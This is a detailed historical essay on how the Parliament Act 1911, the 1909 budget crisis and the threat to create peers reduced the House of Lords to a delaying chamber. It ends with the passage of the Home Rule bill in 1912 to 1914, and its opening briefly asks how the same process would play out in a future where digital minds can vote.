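# How elected governments reduced the hereditary House of Lords to a delaying chamber, and whether a human-only chamber would go the same way

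## The House of Lords before 1911 and the power it held

The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. Until 1911 it could block any bill the elected House of Commons had passed, although most members of the Lords sat there only because they had inherited a title. Over the following century elected governments took that power away, and by 2026 they had removed the hereditary members too. How did governments do this, and how much did the chamber's lack of legitimacy (public acceptance of its right to use its power) help them? Would a legislative chamber reserved for humans lose its powers in the same way if digital minds (AI systems or copies of human brains running on computers) had the vote and outnumbered human voters?

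### How a bill became law

A bill needed the agreement of both chambers and then royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, to become an Act. Each chamber took a bill through much the same steps, which *Jogging Along by the Parliamentary Train?* (Little, 2019) describes for the 1860s. At second reading, members debated the principle of the bill and could reject it. They amended it in committee and at the report stage, and a third reading closed the debate. If the Lords changed a bill that had started in the Commons, the Commons had to agree to the changes. The two chambers could in theory exchange amendments indefinitely, but an unfinished bill normally lapsed at the end of the session, a working period of Parliament that often lasted about a year. A government facing a hostile House of Lords therefore had to bargain, drop the bill or begin again.

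Royal assent had become a formality by the middle of the nineteenth century. The prime minister, Viscount Palmerston, explained why in a speech in 1860 (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 July 1860 vol 159 cc1383-507*). The ministers who advised the monarch sat in Parliament. If both chambers passed a bill against their wishes, they would have to resign and make way for ministers who agreed with it, so the monarch never received a bill that the government wanted refused.

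Palmerston told MPs that they could remove the need for the Lords' consent only by revolution or by an Act of Parliament, to which the Lords would have to agree. So no one could lawfully weaken the chamber without its own vote. Ministers had one way to get that vote, which was to have the monarch appoint enough new members to change the majority. Queen Anne did this in 1712, and the government threatened to do it in 1832.

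### Who sat in the Lords

Most members were hereditary peers, who held inherited titles. All of them were men, since women who inherited a title could not take a seat until 1963. Peers with only Scottish or Irish titles elected some of their number to sit for the rest. Twenty-six Church of England bishops also sat in the House, along with a few law lords, senior judges who heard the country's final appeals. Antoine notes in *The House of Lords Reform* that the law lords held their seats for life under an Act of 1876, long before other life peers existed.

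Around 1906 the House of Lords had 602 members, of whom only 88 called themselves Liberals, according to UK Parliament's *"Mr Balfour's poodle"?*. Most of the other 514 were Conservatives or their allies, the Liberal Unionists. In the Commons elected in 1906, the Liberals held 377 of the 670 seats.

The Conservatives had been ahead for decades before that alliance. In 1869 Earl Granville, who led the Liberals in the Lords, put the Conservative majority at 60 to 70 in a chamber of 433 voting members. His count excluded the bishops and Liberals who usually voted with the Conservatives. Little quotes him explaining that the Liberal whip had lost 45 names from his list since 1850, some because a title had died out or its holder had become incapable, others because the peer or his heir had turned Conservative. Without elections, the chamber had no regular way to reverse this drift. The Liberal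 prime minister, William Gladstone, asked Queen Victoria for more Liberal peers in the summer of 1869, and she grudgingly allowed about ten.

A Liberal split over Ireland turned this lead into complete dominance. In 1886 Gladstone proposed to give Ireland its own parliament, a policy known as Home Rule. Part of his party joined the Conservatives to defeat the bill in the Commons and then fought the next election as Liberal Unionists. *The Salisbury Doctrine*, a House of Lords Library research note (Dymond and Deadman, 2006), records that the Liberal Unionist peers allied with the Conservatives from 1886. The remaining Liberal peers were too few to win a contested vote against them.

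### Taxation

The Lords had long since conceded that they could not amend taxes. This was a convention, an unwritten constitutional rule that politicians treat as binding but courts do not enforce. In 1671 the Lords tried to cut a proposed duty on white sugar from a penny a pound to just over a halfpenny. The Commons resolved without dissent that the Lords ought not to alter the rate of a tax; NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* reprints the record of that resolution. A 1678 resolution went further, claiming for the Commons the sole right to deal with bills on taxation and government spending, as the House of Commons' *Financial Privilege* recounts.

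Neither resolution stopped the Lords from rejecting an entire tax bill. Palmerston counted about thirty-six bills repealing duties that had failed there since 1714. In 1860 the peers rejected the bill to abolish the duty on paper, which involved far more revenue. The Commons had also planned the year's taxes as one scheme, raising one to make up for cutting another, so losing one part upset the whole. Palmerston nevertheless thought the Lords could reasonably have concluded that MPs were losing their enthusiasm for the bill, because its Commons majority had fallen from 53 at second reading to 9 at third reading. He moved three resolutions in reply, the last of which asserted that the Commons could protect its control of taxation by the way it framed its bills.

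In 1861 Gladstone, then the minister in charge of finance, put the repeal of the paper duty into a single bill with the income tax and the duties on tea and sugar. Hansard records that one MP who wanted to split the bill complained that members could no longer decide on each tax separately and could only vote confidence or no confidence in the government. The Spectator reported in May 1861 that the arrangement deprived the Lords of their veto, and that the Conservative leader, the Earl of Derby, had denied any intention of resisting it. The Lords kept their veto in law, but to use it on one tax they would now have to reject the entire year's finances, and they never rejected a whole budget before 1909.

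### Who could vote for the Commons

Over the same decades three Acts enlarged the electorate. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters from 366,000 to 650,000, about 18 per cent of adult men, according to Modern History Review. A newer count by Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, is a little lower. At the 1847 election at most 16.6 per cent of adult men were registered, and probably nearer 15 per cent, since some were registered in several constituencies.

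The share of men who could vote varied widely from place to place, because most qualifications depended on property and property values differed. About one man in fifty could vote in the Irish county of Mayo, and perhaps more than half could in the Yorkshire town of Beverley. The rule that gave a vote to borough householders whose property was worth £10 a year in rent admitted at most 9 per cent of men in Stoke and 25 per cent in the London borough of Lambeth. Voters also had to meet conditions on length of residence and payment of local taxes, and pay a shilling a year to register, as History of Parliament's *Who could vote?* (2026) explains.

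The second Act, in 1867, gave the vote to male heads of household in the boroughs and roughly doubled the electorate. By 1869 a third of adult men qualified, according to South West Heritage Trust's *Electoral registers*. The third Act, in 1884, extended the householder's vote to the counties. About 40 per cent of men and all women still had no vote at the 1885 election, according to LSE's *History of General Elections*.

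The franchise had changed little by 1910. Winston Churchill, then Home Secretary, told the Commons that the registers held 7,705,602 names, against an estimated 12,033,000 adult men (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 February 1911 vol 21 cc675-6*, 1911). He warned that the registers included an unknown but "certainly very large" number of duplicates, many of them men entitled to vote in more than one place, so the true share of men with a vote was below the 64 per cent that the two figures suggest. Women, of whom the 1901 census had counted more than twelve million over the age of twenty-one, could not vote in parliamentary elections. UK Parliament's *The vote for some* puts the 1910 electorate at 28 per cent of adults, which means that nearly three in four adults had no part in electing the Commons that fought the Lords that year.

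Even so, the number of people who could vote for MPs had grown more than tenfold since 1831. Apart from the handful of law lords, members of the Lords still qualified by inheriting a title, receiving a new one or becoming a bishop.

### Salisbury's doctrine

The wider franchise made the veto harder to defend. The Duke of Wellington, who led the Tory peers in the 1830s, is associated with the view that the Lords should let through bills they detested when refusal risked serious disorder. In the 1860s the journalist Walter Bagehot described the result as "a sort of hypothetical veto". The peers might reject a bill two or three times, but they would give way if the Commons kept sending it up. Both men assumed that the Commons represented the nation.

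The third Marquess of Salisbury, who entered the Lords in 1868 and was later prime minister three times, attacked that assumption. He agreed that no chamber could resist the settled opinion of the nation, but he thought an election showed that opinion only on the questions voters had been deciding. On a new question, or late in a parliament when opinion had moved, he believed MPs had no mandate, the authority a government claims for a policy it was elected on. The Lords could then refuse the bill, and ministers could put it to the voters. If the voters backed them, the Lords would have to yield. The historian Corinne Comstock Weston, whom Antoine quotes, named this the referendal theory because it made the Lords responsible for referring disputed bills to the electorate. The Salisbury convention of 1945 is a different rule, named after a later marquess.

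The peers followed this theory at least once. In 1868 they voted 192 to 97 against Gladstone's bill to suspend new appointments in the established Protestant Church of Ireland. The Liberals then won an election fought largely on the future of that Church, with a majority of 112. When Gladstone's bill to disestablish the Church reached the Lords in 1869, Salisbury argued that the nation had decided, and the bill passed its second reading by 179 votes to 146. The peers later secured better financial terms for the clergy, but they accepted disestablishment.

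Salisbury was franker in a private letter of 1872, which Dymond and Deadman reprint. He recommended the doctrine to a colleague as sound in theory, popular, and "so rarely applicable as practically to place little fetter upon our independence". Under the doctrine, the Lords had to yield only after an election on the very bill in dispute, and such elections would be rare.

Liberals objected that it also gave the Lords a say in when elections took place. The argument peaked in 1884, when the peers refused to pass the third Reform Bill unless the government also redrew the constituencies. Salisbury said that so large a change should go to the voters first. Gladstone told the Queen that he knew of no case in which a defeat in the Lords had led to a dissolution of the Commons, and that accepting such a principle would make the elected chamber the inferior one. Salisbury replied that he claimed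 no power to force an election, because ministers were free to accept the loss of their bill. They were, but this left a government to choose between giving up a major policy and risking its majority at a moment its opponents had picked. An immediate election in 1884 would also have taken place on the old franchise, so the men whom the bill was meant to enfranchise could not have voted in it. The two sides compromised, and the Lords passed the bill once the government had introduced a second one to redistribute seats.

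Home Rule gave Salisbury his greatest success. Gladstone returned to office in 1892 on a long programme of reforms headed by Home Rule, with a majority of 40 that included the Irish Nationalists. His second Home Rule bill passed the Commons by 34 votes on 1 September 1893. A week later the Lords refused it a second reading by 419 to 41, a margin that Lexden calls the largest in the chamber's history. Salisbury denied that the Commons had any mandate for Home Rule, arguing that nobody could tell which of the programme's many promises had won the election. He also added a new condition, that the "predominant partner" in the United Kingdom, by which he came to mean England above all, had to consent. Andrew Adonis, a historian of the peerage whom Dymond and Deadman quote, regards this as manipulation, because Salisbury knew that Gladstone could not meet the condition.

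The government did not call an election over the bill. Gladstone wanted to, but his colleagues refused, according to Library Ireland's *The Electorate and Home Rule*, a Unionist account. The Liberals lost the 1895 election, and the same account treats the result as the voters' approval of what the Lords had done. By Salisbury's own reasoning about the 1892 election, the result cannot prove that, because voters in 1895 had many concerns besides Ireland. But it does show that a government could not count on public anger when the peers rejected its most important bill.

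The doctrine's main weakness was that, in practice, only Liberal governments had to satisfy it. Lord Rosebery, who succeeded Gladstone as prime minister, complained to the Queen in April 1894 that under a Conservative government there was "practically no House of Lords", whereas a Liberal one met constant opposition. According to the historian Robert Ensor, the Lords had not interfered with a single Conservative measure during the six years of Conservative rule before 1892.

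## The threat to create new peers, 1909 to 1911

In August 1911 the House of Lords could still reject any bill, and most of its members detested the Parliament Bill, which would replace their veto with a power to delay. But they let it pass because George V had promised to appoint enough new peers to outvote them if they refused.

No law limited how many peers the monarch could create. By convention he acted on the advice of ministers, and a new peer could vote as soon as he had taken his seat. A government with the monarch's agreement could therefore give itself a majority in the Lords within days, without passing an Act.

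### The precedents of 1712 and 1832

In the winter of 1711 to 1712 Queen Anne's ministers were negotiating peace with France and lacked a reliable majority in the Lords. The Queen created twelve peers to give them one. In a debate of August 1911 Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, recalled that Sir Miles Wharton had refused her offer of a peerage (Hansard, *Creation of Peers*). Wharton had understood peerages to be rewards for past services and would not accept one in return for a vote.

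In 1832 the threat to create new peers was enough to get Earl Grey's bill to reform the Commons through the Lords. The Lords had rejected the bill, and when MPs passed it again, the peers voted to postpone the clauses abolishing the smallest constituencies. Grey asked William IV for as many as eighty new peers. The King refused, Grey resigned, and the Duke of Wellington tried to form a government and failed. The King then promised Grey the new peers. Wellington and his followers stayed away from the remaining votes, and the bill became law without a mass creation of peers.

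Politicians still disagreed about whether a government could properly use the power in this way. Balfour quoted Lord Brougham, a member of Grey's government, from memory. In Balfour's account, Brougham later said that the King could create any number of peers and could also send a regiment of Guards to turn the peers out, but that both acts would be equally unconstitutional.

### The budget of 1909

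In 1906, after the Liberals' election victory, the peers amended the government's Education Bill so heavily that the Commons dropped it, and they rejected a bill to stop men voting in more than one constituency. In 1908 they rejected, by 272 votes to 96, a bill to reduce the number of public houses. They chose their targets with some care, passing a bill to protect trade unions from lawsuits and another to create old-age pensions, both of which had strong working-class support.

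The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, responded in June 1907 with a Commons resolution calling for a law to ensure that the Commons' final decision would prevail within a single parliament. MPs passed it by 432 to 147, but the peers were free to ignore it because a resolution of one chamber could not bind the other.

In 1909 David Lloyd George, the minister in charge of finance, needed money for the pensions and for new battleships. His budget raised the top rate of income tax from 1s in the pound (5 per cent) to 1s 2d, and added a super-tax of 6d in the pound for people with incomes over £5,000 a year. It also increased death duties and the duties on spirits, tobacco and alcohol licences. Landowners objected above all to new taxes on land, including a 20 per cent tax on the rise in a site's value, payable when the land changed hands.

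The Commons passed the budget by 379 votes to 149. On 30 November the Lords refused it a second reading by 350 votes to 75, as Hansard's *HL Deb 30 November 1909 vol 4 cc1233-346* (1909) records. The Marquess of Lansdowne, who led the Unionists (the Conservatives and Liberal Unionists) in the Lords, proposed the motion. It extended Salisbury's doctrine to taxation by declaring that the House was not justified in agreeing to the budget until voters had judged it.

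The Earl of Crewe, who led the Liberal peers, objected that a government two years into its term would now have to draw up its taxes to suit the Lords. Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India, had argued that the peers were only doing what they had done with the paper duty in 1860. Crewe replied that the two cases would be parallel only if the peers had rejected every tax bill of that year. He warned that the Liberals would now seek guarantees against the Lords, if necessary in an Act of Parliament.

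In the Commons, the new prime minister, H. H. Asquith, faced the difficulty that the Lords had broken no law. He said in a speech reprinted in *Proceedings in Parliament (1909-32)* that most of the country's constitutional practice rested on usage, custom and convention. MPs declared the rejection a breach of the constitution, and Asquith called an election.

Lansdowne later explained that his party had fought because the Lords could force an election in 1909, which gave them a real chance of winning.

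### Two elections and a failed conference

The Unionists nearly won the January 1910 election. They gained more than a hundred seats compared with 1906, and the Liberals lost more than a hundred.

| Party | Seats, January 1910 | Seats, December 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 275 | 272 |
| Unionists | 273 | 272 |
| Irish Nationalists | 82 | 84 |
| Labour | 40 | 42 |

UK Parliament calls the January election result inconclusive. Asquith stayed in office with the support of Labour and the Irish Nationalists, which gave him a majority of 124. The Irish disliked the budget's tax on spirits. Their leader, John Redmond, would support the budget only if the government also dealt with the Lords' veto, the main obstacle to Home Rule.

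Labour and Irish support also limited what Asquith could propose. Under an earlier Liberal scheme, the Ripon plan, MPs and a delegation of peers would have settled disputes by voting together. Bogdanor (2014) argues that both Labour and the Irish would have rejected it, because the Irish insisted that the Lords' veto should only delay bills.

On 14 April 1910 the Commons approved the principle that ordinary bills could become law without the Lords' consent, by 346 votes to 243, according to Hansard's *Bills other than Money Bills*. Asquith told MPs the same day that if the peers refused to accept it, he would advise the King on how to give the policy legal effect. If that failed, he would resign or call an election. He also promised not to call an election unless he could be sure that the voters' decision would become law. Two weeks later the Lords accepted the budget, treating the January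 election as the voters' approval of it.

Edward VII had let Asquith know that he would not create peers for this purpose until after a second election. He died on 6 May, and the parties agreed to talk rather than press the new King, George V, at once. Four leaders from each side met 21 times between 17 June and 10 November. Electric Scotland lists them as Asquith, Lloyd George, Crewe and Augustine Birrell for the government, and Balfour, Lansdowne, Austen Chamberlain and Lord Cawdor for the opposition.

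The Liberal and Unionist negotiators made progress on financial bills. For other disputes they considered a joint sitting of both Houses, with few enough peers that a Liberal government with a Commons majority of fifty could outvote the Lords. Asquith's majority was 124, so he could have carried Home Rule on those terms. The Unionists therefore wanted a separate rule for "constitutional" bills, including Home Rule. The Liberals would exempt bills on the monarchy and the Protestant succession, but they could not exempt Home Rule and keep Irish support. Lloyd George privately suggested a coalition government, and Balfour turned it down after consulting his colleagues. Balfour then wrote to Asquith that there was little use in meeting again, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *Break up of the constitutional conference*.

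### The King's promise

Asquith decided on a second election but, because of his promise in April, would not fight it without an assurance from the King. On 15 November 1910 the cabinet asked George V to agree to use his powers to give effect to the government's policy if the new House of Commons backed it by "an adequate majority". Those powers included creating peers. The King discussed the request with Asquith and Crewe and agreed, reluctantly according to Crewe. The cabinet had advised him to keep the understanding secret until he had to act on it, and Asquith disclosed it to the Commons only on 7 August 1911.

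Asquith said then that he had never called it a pledge or a guarantee, because it left open the size of the majority and the final shape of the Bill. By his account, if the King had refused, ministers would have resigned. Balfour might have taken office, but the Commons would have denied him money within a week, and he too would have had to call an election. The King's refusal would then have become a campaign issue.

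Lord Rosebery, the former Liberal prime minister, thought Asquith had treated the King badly. George V had been on the throne only months when ministers asked him for a second election within a year and a promise about a bill that the Commons had hardly begun to consider. Rosebery thought the King could fairly have asked to consult former ministers first, but he did not accept that a government with a large Commons majority had a duty to send the King to its opponents.

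The December election left the parties almost where they had been, with a majority of 126 for the government and its allies.

### How many peers the government needed

The Commons passed the Parliament Bill on 15 May 1911. The Lords gave it a second reading, which conceded its principle, and then rewrote it. Lansdowne's main amendment would have required a vote of the electorate on Home Rule and other measures of great importance, reviving the exemption that the Unionists had sought at the conference. In July ministers asked the King to honour his promise to create new peers, and he agreed. According to UK Parliament's *The Conservatives split*, he wanted the Lords to debate the Commons' objections before he created any. The peers would therefore vote on whether to insist on their amendments knowing that he would create new peers if they did.

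To win, the government needed more new peers than the difference between its opponents and its supporters. That difference depended on who turned up.

| Assumption about who votes | For the government | Against | New peers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 602 members, by party, as in 1906 | 88 | 514 | 427 |
| All 600 members, with 90 for the government | 90 | 510 | 421 |
| The same votes as on the 1909 budget | 75 | 350 | 276 |
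| Only the 114 who resisted in 1911, with no Conservative or bishop helping the government | 81 | 114 | 34 |

The estimate of over 400 assumes that every non-government peer would attend and vote against the government. Viscount Midleton, a Unionist, gave the figures of 600 members and 80 or 90 government votes in Hansard's *HL Deb 10 August 1911 vol 9 cc987-1045* (1911). He also pointed out that the chamber seated 275. Journal of Liberal History's *The House of Lords pass the Parliament Bill* puts the promised creation at over 200, which is closer to the turnout on the budget. Asquith's list of candidates had about 250 names.

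Some of those who wanted to resist expected the King to create few new peers or none. Lansdowne told them that the number could be small only because he was holding most of the party back, and that the government would need the full 400 or 500 if every Unionist followed their example. Viscount Morley, speaking for the government, ended the uncertainty on 10 August when he said that if the Bill fell that night, the King would create peers "sufficient in number to guard against any possible combination" of its opponents.

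### Yield or resist

If the threat was real, the peers would lose their veto whether or not they resisted. If they resisted, they would also lose their majority, and the two-year delay that the Bill left them would be useless to them, because a House with a Liberal majority would not hold up Liberal bills. Yielding would let them keep both the majority and the delay. In May, The Spectator (1911) had described the choice as one between the Bill with 500 new peers and the Bill without them.

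Resisting was a bet that the threat to create peers was a bluff. Let *p* be the chance that the threat was real, *V* the value to a peer of keeping the veto, and *D* the value of keeping the majority and the delay. Resisting was the better choice only if (1 − *p*) × *V* was greater than *D*. Morley's statement brought *p* close to 1, which made (1 − *p*) × *V* close to zero. A peer who still wanted to resist had to believe that the delay was worthless or be acting on principle.

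In Hansard's *HL Deb 09 August 1911 vol 9 cc883-982* (1911), Lansdowne argued that the two-year delay was worth having because it would give Unionists time to turn the public against a Home Rule bill, whereas a Liberal majority in the Lords would pass the bill at once. He also worried that a hostile upper chamber might obstruct the next Unionist government when it tried to rebuild the constitution. Above all, he dreaded seeing 500 men take their seats on humiliating terms.

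The Earl of Halsbury, a former Lord Chancellor in his eighties, led the resisters. He asked whether the government had promised not to repeat the threat the following year, since the delay would be useless if the government could use the King's power to create peers at every disagreement. Viscount Templetown, who spoke for Unionists in the north of Ireland, made the same point about Home Rule and estimated that the delay would be eighteen months in practice. He had asked the Unionist clubs of Ireland how they wanted him to vote, and 121 had replied in favour of resistance. The Earl of Selborne went further, saying that an openly single-chamber Parliament would be safer than one with such a weakened House of Lords.

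Those who favoured yielding replied that, as far as anyone knew, the King's promise covered only this Bill. That was true, but he could still make another promise later. One resister argued that carrying out the threat would do more than yielding to prevent a repeat, because public anger would deter future ministries. The fourth Marquess of Salisbury, son of the former prime minister, suggested that a Unionist government could create peers of its own. Midleton answered that his party could hardly denounce the practice as an outrage and then copy it.

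Halsbury also denied that the resisters would be to blame for the new peers. He said that a man who refuses to hand his watch to a highwayman is not responsible for having his throat cut. The comparison was fair on the question of blame, but it didn't show that resisting would save the Lords' veto. Halsbury claimed that insisting on the amendments would kill the Bill until the next session. Rosebery replied that the government could end the session the next day and pass the Bill within about six weeks.

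The Spectator (1911) wrote that most of the resisters acted from a sense of public duty, but that part of the movement wanted to break free of Lansdowne and Balfour.

### The vote of 10 August 1911

Lansdowne advised his followers to stay away, but the resisters could still outnumber the government's regular supporters and defeat the Bill. The Earl of Camperdown, who also opposed the Bill, would have preferred every Unionist to register a protest and walk out. Halsbury's group refused, so he voted with the government, though he had condemned its conduct. Curzon, who had attacked the ministers' advice to the King only two days earlier, pleaded with the resisters, saying that fewer than a hundred men might impose a new constitution on the whole House.

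The motion not to insist on Lansdowne's amendment passed by 131 votes to 114 on 10 August, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 10 August 1911 vol 9 cc1045-77* (1911), though some accounts date the vote to 11 August. The King's diary entry for 10 August, quoted in Hardie's *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911*, supports the Hansard date. In it, George V recorded hearing the news at eleven at night and his relief at escaping "any further humiliation by a creation of peers".

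About 355 members, well over half the House, did not vote. The majority included 37 Conservatives and 13 bishops. Without the bishops' votes, the government would still have won by 118 to 114. If the 37 Conservatives had stayed away, as Lansdowne advised, the government would have lost by 94 to 114, and the King would have had to keep his promise to create new peers.

### How clear the mandate was

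Asquith claimed that voters had approved the Bill twice, in principle in January 1910 and in detail in December. The January claim is weak because the Lords had forced that election over the budget, as Rosebery pointed out, and the Liberals nearly lost it. Unionist candidates won more votes than Liberal ones in both 1910 elections, though many seats were uncontested. Most adults also could not vote in either election.

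The December election is better evidence because by then the government had published its Bill and Lansdowne had offered a rival scheme of joint sittings and referendums. Parties that supported the Bill won 398 of the 670 seats. Even without the Irish Nationalists, the Liberals and Labour had 314 seats to the Unionists' 272. The result had barely changed since January, which suggests no great public enthusiasm but also meant that the peers had little to hope for from a third election. One critic of the Bill told the Lords that nobody had suggested another election would change the result.

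The government had good grounds for saying that the country accepted a limit on the veto, but much weaker grounds for saying that it had approved Home Rule, the first major use of that limit. Balfour complained that Liberal candidates had barely mentioned Home Rule, and Lexden (2014), in *On this day a century ago the Tories staked all on Ulster*, agrees that it hardly featured in the December election. Rosebery argued that if the election had been a referendum on the Lords, it could not also have authorised Home Rule. Yet the Irish wanted the Bill in order to get Home Rule, which Lansdowne's amendment would have put to the voters separately.

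The King had asked for an "adequate" majority, but nobody had defined the word, so in practice the decision was his. The government returned with a majority two seats larger than it had held in January, and he accepted it. His condition had required little more than that the government not lose.

### What made the threat possible

The threat depended on the absence of a legal limit on the number of peers. If the law had allowed only fifty new peers, Asquith could have overcome the 114 who resisted in August 1911, but not the 350 who had rejected the budget. Balfour pointed to the United States, Australia and South Africa, whose constitutions gave the executive no power to flood the second chamber with new members.

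The threat also depended on the Lords' opponents controlling who joined the chamber. If the peers had chosen their own new members, Asquith could have gained nothing by enlarging the House. The king appointed new peers, but he needed ministers who could get money from the Commons. In 1911 only the Liberals could do that, which gave them control over admission to the Lords.

In 1719 the Lords tried to limit the monarch's power to create peers. They passed a bill that would have allowed only six more than the existing number, apart from replacements for titles that died out, but the Commons rejected it. In August 1911 Lansdowne listed limiting this power among the tasks for the next Unionist government, because the Lords could not do so without an Act of Parliament.

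## Passing laws without the Lords: the Parliament Act 1911

The Parliament Act received royal assent on 18 August 1911, eight days after the peers gave way. Section 1 allows money bills to become law without the consent of the Lords, and section 2 does the same for most other bills. The shorter sections that follow protect the Speaker's decisions from the courts, exclude one minor kind of bill and shorten the life of a parliament.

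### Money bills

Section 1 of the *Parliament Act 1911* gives the Lords one month to pass a money bill without amendment. If they do not, the bill goes for royal assent anyway, unless the Commons votes otherwise. This applies only if the bill reached the Lords at least a month before the end of the session.

A money bill must be a public bill, meaning one that changes the general law. It may deal "only" with national taxation, spending for financial purposes, government borrowing, the management of public money, and minor matters connected with these. Local taxes and local loans do not count. Because of the word "only", a tax bill that includes an unrelated policy falls entirely outside section 1, so MPs cannot use it to get that policy past the Lords in a month.

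The Speaker, the MP who presides over the Commons, decides whether a bill meets the definition of a money bill and signs a certificate if it does. He must first consult two senior MPs if he can, and no court may question his decision. *Money Bills*, guidance for the lawyers who draft government bills, adds that the Speaker gives no reasons. In the 1944–45 session, the Family Allowances Bill did not get a certificate, because its spending had a social purpose. A 1921 bill to protect British industries did get one because it taxed imports, and a tax counts whatever its aim.

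Ministers said in 1911 that section 1 would restore the practice from before the peers rejected the budget. According to *Money Bills*, the definition probably covered more bills than the old convention had protected. But it did not cover every budget. The annual Finance Bill, which puts the budget into law, often gets a certificate, but the Hansard Society finds that more often it does not, because it contains matters such as tax administration. The Lords could legally delay an uncertified Finance Bill under section 2, and only convention stops them.

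No bill has ever become law under section 1, though the Commons has sometimes had to prevent the section from taking effect accidentally. In 1934 the Lords overlooked a bill on land settlement in Scotland and passed it after the one-month deadline, so MPs voted that section 1 should not apply.

### Other public bills

For most other public bills, the Act replaced the veto with a delaying power. The original wording, which *137. George V* reprints, set four conditions for passing a bill without the Lords:

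1. The Commons passed the bill in three successive sessions, whether or not an election came between them.
2. The bill reached the Lords at least one month before the end of each session.
3. The Lords rejected it in each session.
4. At least two years passed between the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session and the day the Commons passed it in the third.

After the third rejection the bill went for royal assent, unless the Commons decided otherwise. In 1949 a second Parliament Act reduced the requirement to two sessions and one year.

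The two years began at the bill's second reading in the Commons, so part of the delay ran while MPs were still debating the bill. An earlier version of the clause, printed in Hansard (1911), started the count when a minister introduced the bill. Moving the start to second reading lengthened the delay, usually by a few weeks.

Under the Act, a bill counted as rejected unless the Lords passed it unchanged or with only those amendments that the Commons accepted. The peers therefore could not block the procedure by avoiding a vote or by passing a bill with changes that MPs refused.

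The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), another guide for government drafters, explains a problem that this definition created in the final session. If the Lords did nothing, nobody could be sure that they had rejected the bill until the session ended, but the end of the session would kill the bill before the King could approve it. The practical answer is to treat the bill as rejected at the last moment when the Lords could still have passed it.

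The Commons also had to send up the same bill each time. Without that rule, MPs could have used one bill to meet the two-year requirement and then passed a different one. The Act did allow MPs to update the bill for the passage of time, such as by correcting the year in its title, and to include amendments that the Lords had made in the previous session. The Speaker had to certify both kinds of change.

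If MPs rewrote a bill in the second or third session, they had to start the two years again. MPs who had second thoughts could instead send the Lords the original text with a list of suggested amendments. Any amendment the peers agreed to went into the bill. If the peers refused, the Commons could still pass the original without their consent.

Finally, the Speaker certified that the Commons had met all the conditions. Again, no one, including the Lords, could challenge his certificate in court. The opening words of the finished Act named only the monarch and the Commons, omitting the usual mention of the Lords.

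### What the Lords could still veto

The Act left five kinds of legislation outside the new procedure.

| Kind of legislation | Why the exclusion matters |
|---|---|
| Bills to extend a parliament beyond five years | MPs need the Lords' consent to postpone an election |
| Bills that start in the Lords | A government expecting resistance must start its bill in the Commons |
| Private bills, which give special powers to particular people, companies or local bodies | The Lords keep an equal say over schemes such as a railway across other people's land |
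| Provisional order bills, which confirm orders made by ministers or public bodies, for example on compulsory purchase | The Lords keep the same say when such a scheme begins as an official order |
| Delegated legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act | Where the existing Act requires both chambers to approve the rules, the Lords can block them |

The Act names only the first and fourth of these as exceptions. The others follow from its wording. A bill that begins in the Lords cannot be "sent up" to them from the Commons, a private bill is not a public bill, and delegated legislation is not a bill. The omission of delegated legislation came to matter more as ministers made more law that way.

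The exception for bills to extend a parliament protected the main argument for the Act, which was that the Commons could claim the final decision because its members had to answer to voters. If MPs could postpone elections by themselves, a majority that had lost public support could stay in office and keep overruling the Lords. The clause that Hansard printed in April 1911 did not yet contain this exception.

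In November 1940, during the Second World War, the *Prolongation of Parliament Act* (1940) extended the existing parliament's maximum term from five years to six, with the Lords' consent. Lawyers later argued over whether the Commons could first use the Parliament Act procedure to repeal the exception requiring that consent, and then extend Parliament's life alone.

### Why parliaments became shorter

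Section 7 cut the maximum life of a parliament from seven years to five. This partly made up for the loss of the veto, because a Commons with more power would have to face the voters sooner.

It also gave a government less time to overrule the Lords without another election. Since the procedure took at least two years, a government with a seven-year parliament could have begun a bill in the first five years and still finished it before the next election. With a five-year parliament, it had to begin within the first three. A bill begun later would need the support of a newly elected Commons.

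Those later bills would face much the same test as under the third Marquess of Salisbury's doctrine, but a government could avoid it by starting early. The Liberals had won the December 1910 election and did not have to call another until about the end of 1915, so they had ample time for Home Rule.

### The Home Rule Bill, 1912 to 1914

Asquith introduced the third Home Rule Bill on 11 April 1912. It proposed an Irish parliament with limited powers and, according to UK Parliament, kept the supreme authority of the parliament in London. Redmond accepted the bill, but the Conservatives opposed it so fiercely that it did not first pass the Commons until January 1913.

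| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 May 1912 | The Commons gives the bill a second reading, and the two years begin |
| 16 January 1913 | The Commons passes it for the first time, by a majority of 110 |
| 30 January 1913 | The Lords reject it by 326 votes to 69 |
| 7 July 1913 | The Commons passes it again, after defeating a motion to reject it by 352 to 243 |
| 15 July 1913 | The Lords refuse to consider it before an election, by 302 to 64 |
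| 9 May 1914 | The two years end |
| 25 May 1914 | The Commons passes it for the third time, by a majority of 77 |
| 18 September 1914 | The bill receives royal assent, and another Act suspends it |

Hansard's *Government of Ireland Bill* (1912) shows that the second reading debate lasted seven days and ended on 9 May 1912, so the Commons could not complete the Parliament Act's two-year procedure before 9 May 1914. It completed the procedure on 25 May 1914.

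The delay looks shorter if counted from the day the peers first rejected the bill, because more than eight of the twenty-four months had already passed by then. Royal assent came a little under twenty months after that vote, close to the eighteen that Viscount Templetown had predicted in 1911.

In July 1913 Lansdowne proposed that the Lords decline to consider the bill until the government had put it to "the judgment of the country", Century Ireland reports. This was Salisbury's doctrine again, but the peers could no longer enforce it. Asquith did not call an election, and the bill went back to the Commons for a third time.

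In the third session the peers adjourned the second reading debate without naming a day to resume it, instead of voting the bill down. The bill still counted as rejected because they had not passed it.

By then the government wanted to change the bill but could not do so alone. Much of Ulster, the northern province where Protestant opposition to Home Rule was concentrated, refused to accept a parliament in Dublin. According to Centenaries Timeline's *30th January 1913*, the Ulster Unionist leader, Sir Edward Carson, suggested in January 1913 that all nine Ulster counties stay out. Later that year Asquith met Andrew Bonar Law, who had replaced Balfour as Conservative leader, to discuss leaving out four or six. If the Commons had added such a compromise without the Lords' agreement, the bill would no longer have counted as the same bill under the Parliament Act.

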